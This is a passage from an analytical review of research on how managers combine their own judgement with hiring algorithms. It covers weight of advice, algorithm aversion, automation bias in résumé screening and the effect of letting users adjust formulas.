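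Participants who adjusted the algorithm's predictions reached a validity of .28, about what an employer would get by mechanically combining a person's ratings with those predictions at an own weight of .60. This assumes that the person has the holistic group's average validity, .16, and knows nothing valid beyond what the algorithm uses. The person's ratings would then correlate .44 with the algorithm's predictions (.16 divided by the algorithm's validity of .36). Under the same assumptions, an own weight of .20 would give a validity of .35, and an equal split would give .31.

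Participants adjusted the algorithm's predictions case by case, so no single weight describes how much they relied on their own judgement, and the .60 is not an estimate of one. The comparison does suggest that an employer would lose less accuracy by giving managers' judgement a fixed weight of one half than by letting managers adjust predictions freely. This assumes that the participants who made adjustments would have judged about as well without the algorithm as the holistic group did, which is plausible because participants were randomly assigned.

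The narrow intervals in the table reflect differences between participants and give little indication of how the procedures would perform with other applicants. With 40 applicants, a validity of .36 has a standard error of about .14. Matching the 40 to the full set of 236 helps, but even 236 applicants leave a standard error of about .06. All of them also applied for the same kind of job at one airline. The order of the four procedures is more certain than the exact figures because all participants worked on the same 40 applicants.

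### How people felt about the procedures

As in the admissions studies, the results for the prescribed algorithm differed from those for the other methods. Participants rated their autonomy at 3.25 on a five-point scale with the prescribed algorithm, compared with 4.05 with the self-designed algorithm, 4.15 with adjustment and 4.23 with holistic prediction. Those with the prescribed algorithm expected people in their organisation to see them as less responsible for the decision and less in control of it (3.63, against 4.13 to 4.16 in the other groups). Their perceived competence was also lower, at 3.77 against 4.27 to 4.39. The groups did not differ clearly in their fear that technology would make them replaceable.

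The effect on willingness to use the procedure was much weaker than among the students. Average intention ranged from 3.19 for the prescribed algorithm to 3.48 for holistic prediction, and Budzynski found no significant difference among the four groups. Neumann and colleagues found that intention was 0.28 standard deviations higher when people retained autonomy than when they used the prescribed algorithm, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.56. Both analyses are compatible with a small preference for keeping control, or with almost none.

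The hiring experiment's design may explain part of the contrast with the students, who tried every procedure and could compare them. Participants in the hiring experiment knew only their own procedure, so those who weren't offered the chance to set the weights may not have missed it. Budzynski also suggests that being told formulas predict better may have made participants more accepting of the prescribed algorithm, and that they may not have connected an online task with their actual work. The three questions about intention were also an imprecise measure, with a reliability of only .59.

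The group sizes raise another doubt. If participants were equally likely to enter any group, each should have had about 67 people, and groups of 43 and 93 would almost never occur by chance. Unless the researchers planned unequal groups, participants probably dropped out or failed the checks at different rates. For instance, the researchers excluded everyone who finished in less than ten minutes, which may have removed more people from the groups with only ten predictions to make. The 43 who remained with the prescribed algorithm could then be unusually patient or well disposed towards it. This affects the comparison of attitudes but not the validity of the prescribed algorithm, which doesn't depend on who is in the group.

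Participants who felt more autonomous were more willing to use their procedure (a correlation of .46). Willingness had practically no relation to accuracy (−.05), so an employer cannot judge how accurate a procedure is by how willing managers are to use it.

Neumann and his co-authors also examined whether participants were right about how others would see them. Their 2023 article on the hiring experiment, "Adding an egg" in algorithmic decision making, includes a 582-participant study of stakeholders, meaning people such as superiors, colleagues and applicants who form an opinion of the decision-maker. According to *Marvin Neumann*, a summary of his doctoral thesis by the Dutch graduate school IOPS, both users and other people were more positive about algorithms when the user had some autonomy. Managers therefore seem to have some grounds for expecting to lose standing if they follow a prescribed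 formula.

The same summary describes autonomy as an effective solution in three studies and adds that the decisions were better. They were better than decisions based on holistic judgement, but compared with a prescribed algorithm, autonomy made predictions less accurate in the hiring experiment and did not improve them in the admissions studies. Neumann, Niessen and Meijer (2025) make a more careful claim in *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie*, a Dutch-language overview of the thesis research. They write that keeping some autonomy encourages people to use algorithms and often leads to more accurate decisions than holistic prediction.

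### A study in which customising looked harmful

In a conference poster, *Examining the Effects of Experience and Customization on Decision Aid Use*, Stremic, Thiele and Jackson came to a less favourable conclusion about letting managers choose the weights. They recruited 372 people with at least a year of hiring experience from online survey panels. Each participant made 20 hiring decisions, each time predicting the performance of two applicants and choosing one. Like the Groningen participants, they saw scores for cognitive ability, conscientiousness and an interview. They also saw predictions from a decision aid, a formula whose weights a random half of the participants could change. The researchers varied whether participants gained experience with the aid beforehand as well.

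Stremic and colleagues had expected people to rely more on an aid they could customise, but participants who could change the weights made choices and predictions that differed more from the aid's. Participants who had experience with the aid agreed with it more, and agreement was closest among those who had experience and could not customise it. They conclude that customising leads to poorer selection decisions.

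Their measure records agreement with the aid, not how well the chosen applicants later performed, so it does not support so strong a conclusion. If the benchmark was the aid with its original weights, participants who changed the weights and then followed their own version would still disagree with it, whether or not their version was worse. If the three scores are uncorrelated, a formula with weights of 53%, 28% and 19% and a formula with equal weights favour different applicants in about 13% of randomly chosen pairs. A formula that gives the interview 60% and the other two scores 20% each differs from the first formula in about 27% of pairs. Which formula is better depends on how well each score predicts job performance.

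In the Groningen hiring experiment, agreement with the best possible formula would have been a misleading measure of how good a self-designed formula was. At least one participant found weights with a validity of .37, so the best possible weights had a validity of at least .37. The typical self-designed formula had a validity of .31, so it correlated at most about .84 (.31 divided by .37) with the best one and would have favoured a different applicant in roughly 18% of pairs or more. Despite this disagreement, it predicted performance about twice as well as holistic judgement did.

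The result is more worrying if the benchmark was instead the aid with the participant's own weights, because people would then have designed a formula and departed from it when they compared actual applicants. They could do so because the aid only gave advice, whereas in Groningen the self-designed formula made the predictions and nobody could overrule it. Managers who can both choose the weights and ignore the result can depart from a good formula in two ways.

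The two studies also compare customising with different things. Everyone in the poster's experiment had an aid, so it cannot show whether a customised aid is better than none. Both studies compare customised with fixed weights, and they may well agree on this, since the self-designed formulas in Groningen were also less accurate than the prescribed one. The poster therefore supports making a self-designed formula binding once the manager has chosen the weights, but it is not evidence that such formulas predict worse than holistic judgement.

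### From online tasks to real hiring

Unlike the students in the admissions studies, participants in the hiring experiment reported having hiring experience, almost six years on average, and 45% described themselves as directors, managers or vice-presidents. About 62% were from the United States and 32% from India. The researchers tried to screen out people who falsely claimed experience by not revealing which answers would end the survey and by excluding anyone who reported making no hiring decisions. But they relied entirely on participants' own accounts of their careers.

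All the participants in the hiring studies worked from three numbers per applicant. They had not met the applicants, read their applications or talked to a former employer, so they could add almost nothing the formula lacked, and their judgement was bound to look weak. Extra information could change the size of the gap, but it would not necessarily reverse the result. The experts in the meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues often had such information and still did worse than the formula.

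In many firms, the person who designs the formula may also conduct the interviews, so the weight they give the interview rating is partly a weight on their own judgement. In the Groningen experiment, the interviewer was a line manager at the airline whom the participants did not know, so they had no personal reason to give the rating more than the 19% it had in the prescribed algorithm. A manager who has just spent an hour with each applicant might well give the interview more weight, and the validity of .31 for self-designed formulas may be too high for that situation.

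Choosing weights is also easier for three scores than for a long list, because with three, participants can see how changing one percentage affects the others. It is hard to imagine people having the same kind of control over an AI tool that reads whole applications rather than a handful of separate scores, so we would need further evidence before applying the results for self-designed formulas to such tools.

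The most important unknown is whether managers would keep using each procedure at work. On the hiring experiment's averages, if managers follow a prescribed algorithm in 75% of hiring rounds and judge holistically in the rest, the average validity is .75 × .36 + .25 × .16, or .31. A self-designed algorithm that they always follow gives the same validity. If they would follow the prescribed algorithm in fewer than 75% of rounds, the employer does better by letting them choose the weights. The prescribed algorithm breaks even with holistic adjustment when managers follow it in 60% of rounds. These studies measured what people said they would use, after a task that took less than half an hour on average in the hiring experiment, so they cannot show whether managers in a real organisation would follow the prescribed algorithm often enough to reach either figure.

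## How far people move towards an algorithm's recommendation

Most screening tools show managers a score, a ranking or a recommended applicant and let them decide what to do with it. Managers don't set a weight when they use these tools, so researchers have to infer how much weight managers gave their own judgement from the decisions they made.

The usual measure is the weight of advice. A person makes a first estimate, sees a recommendation and then gives a final estimate:

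weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

In the invented example, the manager first rates applicant 5 at 2.5, then learns that the algorithm predicts 4.25, and settles on 3.2. The manager has moved 0.7 of the 1.75 points between the first rating and the prediction, so the weight of advice is .40. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the recommendation, and 1 means that the person adopted it.

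Rearranging the equation gives

final estimate = (1 − weight of advice) × first estimate + weight of advice × recommendation

This has the same form as the combined prediction P = wH + (1 − w)A, so the own weight w is 1 minus the weight of advice. In the example, w is .60, and .60 × 2.5 + .40 × 4.25 = 3.2.

### Where the measure breaks down

If the first estimate equals the recommendation, the denominator is 0 and the weight of advice is undefined. If the two are very close, a small change can produce an extreme value. A manager who first estimates 4.2, sees a prediction of 4.25 and ends at 4.1 has a weight of advice of −2, though the estimate moved only a tenth of a point. If researchers leave such cases out, their average covers only applicants on whom the person and the algorithm clearly disagreed.

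People also move past a recommendation or away from it. For applicant 5, a final rating of 4.6 would give a weight of advice of 1.2, and a final rating of 2.15 would give −0.20. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, followed earlier research in resetting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, so a manager who moves away from the recommendation gets the same value as one who ignores it.

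Groups with the same average weight of advice can also differ in how accurately they judge candidates. The average is .30 if ten managers each move 30% of the way to the algorithm's recommendation, but also if three copy the algorithm and seven ignore it. With the validities from the earlier worked example (.44 for the algorithm, .28 for the person and an overlap of .50), the ten who compromise would each reach a validity of .369, while the mixed group would average .328.

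In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, the weights people gave to an algorithm's advice had a mean of .45 and a standard deviation of .37. Weights spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of .29, and no distribution with a single peak on that range can have one above .33. Participants therefore probably clustered towards 0 and 1, and few may have given the advice close to the average weight.

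Calculating weight of advice also requires an estimate made before the person sees the recommendation. In the Groningen hiring experiment, participants who could adjust the algorithm's predictions saw them before giving their own, so their weight of advice can't be calculated.

### Typical values

In the studies of human advice that Logg and colleagues review, people move on average 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate. Someone given one estimate by a randomly chosen person should generally move 50%, since there is no reason to think either estimate is better. People therefore give their own estimates too much weight, which makes their final estimates less accurate.

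Logg and colleagues asked whether people treat advice differently when it comes from an algorithm. In most of their experiments, every participant received the same number as advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 202 | .45 | .30 |
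| Next chart position of ten songs | 215 | .37 | .21 |
| How much a stranger would like a possible date | 286 | .38 | .26 |
| A person's weight again | 102 | .50 | .35 |
| A visual estimate, with the origin of the advice explained | 671 | .34 | .24 |

Participants moved further towards advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, even when judging romantic attraction. The 119 researchers who forecast the result of the attraction experiment expected human advice to get 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice, but it got about 11 points less. The "algorithm" was only an average of other participants' estimates, so the experiments measure what people expect from something called an algorithm, not how they would respond to a particular kind of software.

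The last row of the table comes from the only experiment in which the two kinds of advice actually differed in quality. The human advice was one random person's estimate, and the algorithm's was based on the estimates of 314 people. By the researchers' benchmark, participants should have moved 50% of the way towards the person's estimate and 100% of the way towards the algorithm's. They fell short by 26 percentage points with the person and 66 with the algorithm, so they underused the algorithm more even though they gave it more weight.

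In hiring, the best weight to give an algorithm's advice depends on how good the algorithm is. In the earlier worked example, the best weight for the manager's own judgement was .17, which corresponds to a weight of advice of .83. The table's values for algorithms imply that participants gave their own judgement a weight between .50 and .66. A manager who used a weight of .50 for every applicant would reach a validity of .42, and one who used .66 would reach .38, compared with .44 for the algorithm alone. No one knows whether managers treat a hiring formula as these participants treated advice about songs and body weight, but if they did something similar, they would lose a noticeable part of the formula's advantage.

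### Preferring an algorithm to other people, and oneself to both

People are less likely to choose an algorithm's estimate over their own than over another person's. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to estimate a US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers. Before making any estimate, participants chose whose answer would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

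So most people were willing to give up their own answer entirely, at least on one unfamiliar question and before they had formed an opinion. A third chose to keep their own answer, in effect setting w to 1. On average, participants thought the algorithm was more accurate than they were, but they also thought they were more accurate than a fellow participant, which can't be true of everyone.

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public, on a weight estimate and three forecasts about business and world politics. The professionals gave little weight to advice, less than the usual 30%, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. When it came from an algorithm, they forecast less accurately than the public, because the public used the advice. The professionals lost accuracy overall even though one of the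 three pieces of forecasting advice was poor and they would have been right to ignore it. It put the chance of sanctions over a cyber attack at 12%, and the sanctions were imposed.

Distrust of machines does not seem to be the main reason people move too little towards an algorithm's recommendation. In one experiment in Conlon and colleagues' *Not Learning from Others* (2026), which involved no algorithm, pairs of people drew balls from an urn to learn about its contents. Participants gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched the balls come out, so they did not have to rely on the partner's report. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky similarly found that people responded too little to AI advice mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own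 information.

Radiologists working with AI gave its information too little weight relative to their own and also failed to allow for the overlap between the two, according to an abstract by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The second error would matter in hiring whenever a manager and an algorithm rely on the same test score, because their agreement would look like independent confirmation when the same evidence had been counted twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes this overlap in a mathematical model, in which the benefit of AI advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

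### The same weight with and without private information

People should move less towards an algorithm's recommendation when they have information the algorithm lacks, and should usually move further when they don't. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) hypothesised that people instead average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weight whether or not they have valuable private information. They call this naïve advice weighting.

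Suppose that an algorithm predicts 3.5 for each of two applicants. The manager has no extra information about the first and would have predicted 2.9, but the difference from the algorithm's prediction is only noise. The manager knows something about the second that is missing from the file and justifies another 0.8 points, and so would have predicted 4.3. The best final predictions are 3.5 and 4.3. A manager who always moves halfway to the algorithm's prediction gives 3.2 and 3.9, which puts too little weight on the algorithm for the first applicant and too much for the second.

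In general, let u be the change that the private information justifies and n the noise in the manager's reading of everything else. The manager's own prediction is A + u + n, and the ideal prediction is A + u. Mixing with a constant own weight w gives A + w(u + n), so the error is

wn − (1 − w)u

Setting w to 0 removes the noise in the manager's judgement but also discards the private information, while setting it to 1 keeps both. If the private information (u) and the noise (n) vary independently around 0, the best constant weight is var(u) / [var(u) + var(n)]. When the two variances are equal, the best weight is .50, and the average squared error is half what it would be if the manager relied entirely on either their own prediction or the model's. To reduce the error further, the manager would have to vary the weight with the information.

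To test this, Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants did tend towards a constant weight on the algorithm's predictions, and this increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The researchers then tested two remedies. In a second experiment, they told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. Participants could then tell more easily which of their own knowledge the algorithm had not used, and their error fell by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and had them use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%.

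In the notation above, people in the third experiment report u but not n, because they no longer restate their own view of what the algorithm has already taken into account. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* also proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust for information it lacks, instead of asking for their own forecast. Its theoretical models show that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when human answers contain random error.

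Varying the weight helps only when people can recognise useful private information, and an experiment can make this easier than a job interview does. The earlier finding that an employer does better with a constant weight than with a manager who switches between judgement and formula assumed that the manager had no skill in choosing when to switch, so it is consistent with these results. In the Groningen experiment, the formula already used all three scores that participants saw, so the ideal adjustment was zero for every applicant. Participants still made adjustments and lost accuracy.

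### Recruiters who follow wrong recommendations

Experiments with résumé-screening tools have mostly looked for the opposite fault, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition, which covers two kinds of error. A recruiter may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or may follow a wrong recommendation.

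In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) showed an advertisement for a human resources manager and two fictitious résumés to 694 French professionals involved in recruitment. One résumé matched the job exactly, and the other was clearly weaker in experience, education, languages and management skills. A control group received no recommendation. The others saw one along with the résumés. It came from either the head of a recruitment agency or the software of an invented start-up, and it favoured either the right or the wrong applicant.

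| Recommendation | Recruiters who ranked the suitable résumé first |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Human expert, right | about 74% |
| Human expert, wrong | 60% |
| Algorithm, right | about 68% |
| Algorithm, wrong | 45% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the totals that Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux report. When the algorithm's recommendation was wrong, more than half of the recruiters put the weaker applicant first. The same wrong recommendation from a human expert made little difference. Yet recruiters said they trusted the expert more, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale. An employer who surveys recruiters about their trust in a tool may therefore learn little about how much the tool influences them.

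Weight of advice can't be calculated from rankings, but comparing choices with those of the control group gives a substitute. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), who compared recommendation algorithms in a simulated hiring task, likewise take into account what people would decide without a recommendation. Assuming nobody in the French experiment moved against the advice, the wrong algorithm changed the choice of about 31% of the recruiters who would otherwise have picked the suitable applicant, while the right algorithm changed the choice of about 11% of those who would otherwise have picked the weaker one. With roughly 140 people in each group, each difference from the control group is uncertain by about plus or minus 11 percentage points, so it is too early to conclude that bad advice is more persuasive than good advice.

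Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux hesitate to attribute the whole result to automation bias. More than a third of the control group preferred the weaker résumé without any prompting, and recruiters may have supposed that the software had detected something they had missed. More experienced recruiters were, if anything, more likely to follow the algorithm when it was wrong, unlike the national security professionals who resisted all advice. The evidence for this effect of experience is thin, since the estimate is less than twice its standard error.

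*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an Austrian experiment in which 93 people, nine in ten of them students, chose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard's recommendations, first for a marketing job and then for a job managing a psychosocial facility. The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated a third because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find the errors only by leaving the overview and opening an applicant's details.

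Participants who opened more pages of details chose more of the right applicants, with correlations of .49 in the first task and .34 in the second. Warning participants that such systems make errors nearly doubled the number of pages they opened in the first task, from 8.3 to 15.2, but did not significantly improve their choices. The warned group averaged 4.39 right choices out of five in that task, against 4.10 in the control group, and the control group did slightly better in the second task. Telling participants that they were responsible for the decision and would have to justify it changed neither their checking nor their choices.

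The correlation may therefore mean only that careful people both check more and choose better. There was also little room for improvement, because every group averaged more than four right choices. If both overrated applicants were in the dashboard's top five, anybody who copied it would have made at most three, so most participants evidently didn't copy it. They had ten minutes for ten applicants in a university computer room, which is more favourable than the conditions of a recruiter with several hundred applications to read in an afternoon.

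### Following a biased AI

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, examined the question using simulated models closer to current AI tools. Its 528 participants screened résumés for 16 high- and low-status occupations across 1,526 scenarios. The résumés were controlled for quality, and names and affinity-group memberships indicated whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The models' racial preferences approximated actual and hypothetical estimates of bias in real systems.

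HR Dive reports that participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a moderately biased AI, their choices leaned towards whichever group it favoured. With a severely biased AI, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations. Wilson and colleagues found that people favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time. In an article for Brookings, the researchers conclude that people cannot adequately identify and correct such biases.

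The 90% figure could arise even if people gave the AI's recommendation only a small weight, because when two candidates are equally good, the person's own judgement is close to a tie and a small weight is enough to decide it. The study is strong evidence that a human reviewer will not stop a biased tool from choosing among similar candidates, which is a common situation in hiring. It is much weaker evidence about what reviewers would do if the tool preferred a clearly worse candidate. Kupfer and colleagues tested a situation closer to that, in which some applicants lacked an essential qualification, and their participants caught many of the errors.

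### Why some studies find too little reliance and others too much

People in the two sets of experiments may have behaved more similarly than the conclusions suggest. Participants who moved 45% of the way towards an almost perfect estimate of a person's weight relied too little on the advice. The French recruiters relied too much on an algorithm's wrong recommendations, which cut the share who picked the suitable applicant from 64% to 45%. The numbers are not strictly comparable, but a person who gives every recommendation a weight of .30 to .50 will rely too little on good advice and too much on bad advice. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the same pattern, except that in their account the person's private information varies rather than the quality of the recommendation.

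How much people seem to follow a recommendation also depends on whether they give ratings or rankings. A rating can move part of the way towards the algorithm's, while a ranking either changes or stays the same. Without a recommendation, the French recruiters rated the suitable résumé only 0.54 points higher than the weaker one on a ten-point scale. If an algorithm rated the weaker résumé two points higher than the suitable one, recruiters who gave its ratings a weight of only .22 would reverse their order. Judging by their ratings alone, they would seem to have mostly kept to their own judgement.

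People who commit to an estimate before they see the advice have their own answer to defend. Most participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues gave an estimate first, whereas the French recruiters read the recommendation alongside the résumés, and the dashboard opened with its assessment of all ten applicants. People who see the advice first may never form an independent opinion. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people who saw an automated ranking before reviewing the applicants were less satisfied with their decision and felt less capable than people who saw it afterwards. This suggests that order matters to people, but satisfaction does not measure how far they moved towards the ranking. The other experiments differ in task, participants and quality of advice as well as in timing, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of timing.

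People rely less on an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion were willing to use the algorithm, or were indifferent, until they saw its errors. Recruiters seldom see a tool's mistakes. They learn how a new employee performs only months later, and they never learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. They may notice a mistake only if they open the file of an applicant the tool ranked low.

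The researchers in all three recruitment experiments wrote the recommendations themselves, so they knew which were wrong or biased. Their results show how people respond to flawed recommendations, but an employer would also need to know how often its own tool makes them. If the tool is right for 95 applicants in 100, recruiters who follow it closely may make fewer mistakes overall than recruiters who resist it, even though they repeat most of its errors.

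## Why decision-makers want to keep control

Managers may want a share in the prediction for several reasons, and these imply different values of w, the weight given to their own judgement. A manager who only wants some say might accept a w of .10. One who believes they judge applicants better than any formula will want most of the weight. One who worries about looking replaceable may care more about being seen to make the decision than about w. The accuracy an employer must give up to get managers to accept a formula therefore depends on why they resist it.

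### What practitioners do and the reasons they give

*Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) reports two surveys of people who make hiring decisions or advise on them, 323 in total. The first survey had 93 respondents, almost all German, and about half belonged to a LinkedIn group for people interested in evidence-based selection. The second had 230, mostly Americans, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first survey, 87% said the method they used most often was a holistic one, as did 82% in the second. The most common holistic method was to weigh up the information in a discussion with colleagues. Only one person in the first survey and 15 in the second mainly used mechanical synthesis, which gives their own rating a fixed weight.

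People who did not always use a formula could choose several reasons from a list.

| Reason for not always using a formula | First survey (86 people) | Second survey (163 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses information they cannot or do not want to quantify | 35% | 18% |
| No formula available | 30% | 16% |
| Colleagues or superiors do not accept formulas | 24% | 28% |
| A formula together with own judgement gives the best decisions | 21% | 23% |
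| Does not believe that formulas give better decisions | 20% | 25% |
| Professional duty to use own judgement | 16% | 23% |
| A formula restricts autonomy | 9% | 23% |
| A formula lowers professional status | 3% | 23% |

The most common reasons in the first survey are at least partly practical. A manager without a formula uses their own judgement by default, and an observer can't distinguish this from insisting on control.

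Autonomy and status matter much more in the second survey, but its data are weaker. Neumann and colleagues explained the difference between holistic and mechanical prediction, then asked whether each of three hiring scenarios was holistic, mechanical or impossible to classify. In the second survey, 70% of respondents got at least one right, 42% at least two and 7% all three. Random guessing would give 70%, 26% and 4%, so many respondents had probably not understood the distinction or had not read the explanation. In the first survey, the figures were 95%, 77% and 43%. Neumann and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the first survey, although people in the second who got at least two right gave similar answers to the other respondents in that survey.

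About a fifth of respondents in each survey believed that combining a formula with their own judgement works best. This is true in the earlier worked example, but the best mix raised validity by only .005. The benefit depends largely on how people combine the two. Respondents who combined them mostly adjusted a formula's result, or used cutoffs to screen out some applicants and then chose among the rest themselves. Neumann and colleagues quote an older objection by the psychologists Grove and Meehl, that if an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot follow both. A fixed weight settles such disagreements in advance, whereas a manager who decides after seeing the formula's result has to settle each one individually.

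### How much control people need

In *Need for Autonomy and Resistance to Standardized Employee Selection Practices* (2014), Nolan and Highhouse started from self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic psychological need. According to Neumann and colleagues' summary, the study found that decision-makers were more likely to use an algorithm they had designed themselves than a prescribed one. In the Groningen experiments, people felt least autonomous with a prescribed algorithm. Neither result shows how small a share of control would be enough.

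Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, varied how much control participants had. Participants used nine facts about each of a set of real high-school students to predict the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. They could use a statistical model built on data from thousands of students, and they knew that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus.

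In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory each made 20 predictions. One group had to use either only the model's predictions or only their own, and 32% chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could change each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose the model. In a third group, they could instead overrule 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount, and 73% chose the model. Both groups with some control made smaller errors than the group with none, because more of them used the model.

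The second experiment, with 816 people on Mechanical Turk, varied how much participants could change the model's predictions. When they could not change them, 47% chose to use the model. This rose to 71% when they could change each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2. Reducing the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 therefore made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. With about 208 people in each group, the difference between 71% and 68% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, so a modest effect remains possible. On average, participants changed the predictions by less than they were allowed to: 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles under the limits of 10, 5 and 2.

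These figures also allow a rough estimate of own weight. In the first experiment, people who predicted without seeing the model's predictions differed from them by 18.7 percentiles on average. People who saw the model's predictions and could change them freely differed by 8.2. If this second group would otherwise have predicted like the first, their own weight was about .44 (8.2 / 18.7). Two-thirds of people accepted an arrangement in which the average change was only 1.3 percentiles. By the same calculation, that is an own weight of about .07, assuming that the online participants' unaided predictions were equally far from the model's.

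Unlike a constant weight, a limit on adjustments gives people nearly full control when they disagree slightly with the model and almost none when they disagree strongly. Even a small adjustment can decide who gets the job. Suppose the manager in the example of five invented applicants may move each average score by up to 0.2 points. Applicant 5, with 4.25, will stay ahead of applicant 1, with 3.75, but applicants 2 and 4 are only 0.125 points apart, so the manager can reverse their order. Among hundreds of applicants with similar scores, even a tight limit could let the manager decide many of the close cases.

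### Whether the effect lasts and whether it improves accuracy

In the first two experiments, people chose a method before they had used the model. In a third, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each of 818 people a method for making ten predictions. The participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more. Those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged were less satisfied than those who could adjust them. People who could adjust them by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as people who could adjust them freely.

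Even after learning about the errors, more than 80% of people in every group chose to use the model in some way. Among those who had been able to adjust it, 30% now chose to use it without adjustment, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. This may mean that having some control improved their opinion of the model. But people without control had made no predictions of their own, so they had not been shown how badly they would have done.

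In the second round, people who adjusted within the limit had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as those who used the model alone (18.2). The average error was 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgement. These errors can be combined with the choices people made in the second experiment. If 47% use a fixed model and the rest use their own judgement, the average error is 21.5. If 71% use a model they can adjust within limits and the rest use their own judgement, it is 19.8. If an employer can make everyone use the fixed model, it is 18.2. These figures are rough because people chose their own method in the second round, but they suggest that adjustability is useful mainly when managers are free to reject the model.

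Two studies have replicated the main result with different tasks. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked German students to forecast share prices. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to predict hourly bicycle rentals.

| Experiment | Permitted change | Limit as a share of the algorithm's average error | Chose the fixed algorithm | Chose the adjustable algorithm |
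|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first | 10 percentiles | 57% | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second | 10 percentiles | 57% | 47% | 71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second | 5 percentiles | 29% | 47% | 71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second | 2 percentiles | 11% | 47% | 68% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | €5 | 37% | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 50 bicycles | 63% | 51% | 74% |

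The replications allowed fairly large changes (third column). They confirm that people like being able to adjust an algorithm, but the evidence that a tiny adjustment is enough comes mostly from the second experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues.

The replications do not show conclusively whether a limit on adjustments improves accuracy. In the bicycle experiment, people who could adjust freely had an average error of 100, compared with 110 for those with a limit and 128 for those offered the fixed model. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. The comparison is also uneven, because about a quarter of the people with a limit had rejected the model, whereas everyone who could adjust freely saw its predictions.

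Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people reject algorithms because they cannot see how the algorithms work. Half the participants saw charts of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the prediction. Among the 180 people who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% chose it with the charts and 60% without them. The difference could be due to chance, but with so few people, the experiment could also have missed a real effect of 10 percentage points or more.

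People want control over predictions from other people as well as from algorithms. In a further study with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's predictions and others another person's. Letting participants adjust the predictions by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used them from 21% to 41% for the other person's predictions and from 46% to 69% for the model's. People seem to dislike committing to any source they cannot correct, so making a tool less machine-like might not reduce resistance to it.

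### Control over the formula or over its result

An employer could let managers shape the formula rather than change its results. Gubaydullina and colleagues compared the two with students. The algorithm was chosen by 69% of those who could adjust its forecasts, 58% of those who could only set how strongly it took market sentiment into account, and 44% of those who had no influence. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over the result. The experiment was too small to establish this, because each group had only about 52 people and the gap between 58% and 69% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. The students who could shape the formula also controlled only one of its four factors, and they knew it was the least influential. In the Groningen experiments, participants set the weights of all the predictors and felt about as autonomous as those who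 adjusted predictions.

Downes, Harris and Allen (2023), in *Getting from valid to useful*, studied employee selection in which decision-makers could modify a statistical model before using it. Being able to modify the model, even slightly, could make it seem more useful. The researchers accept that a modified model may predict somewhat less well, but argue that it can be worth more to an organisation if managers use it. The modifications had no statistically significant effect on hiring rates across racial groups, although supplementary analyses gave some reason for caution about racial bias.

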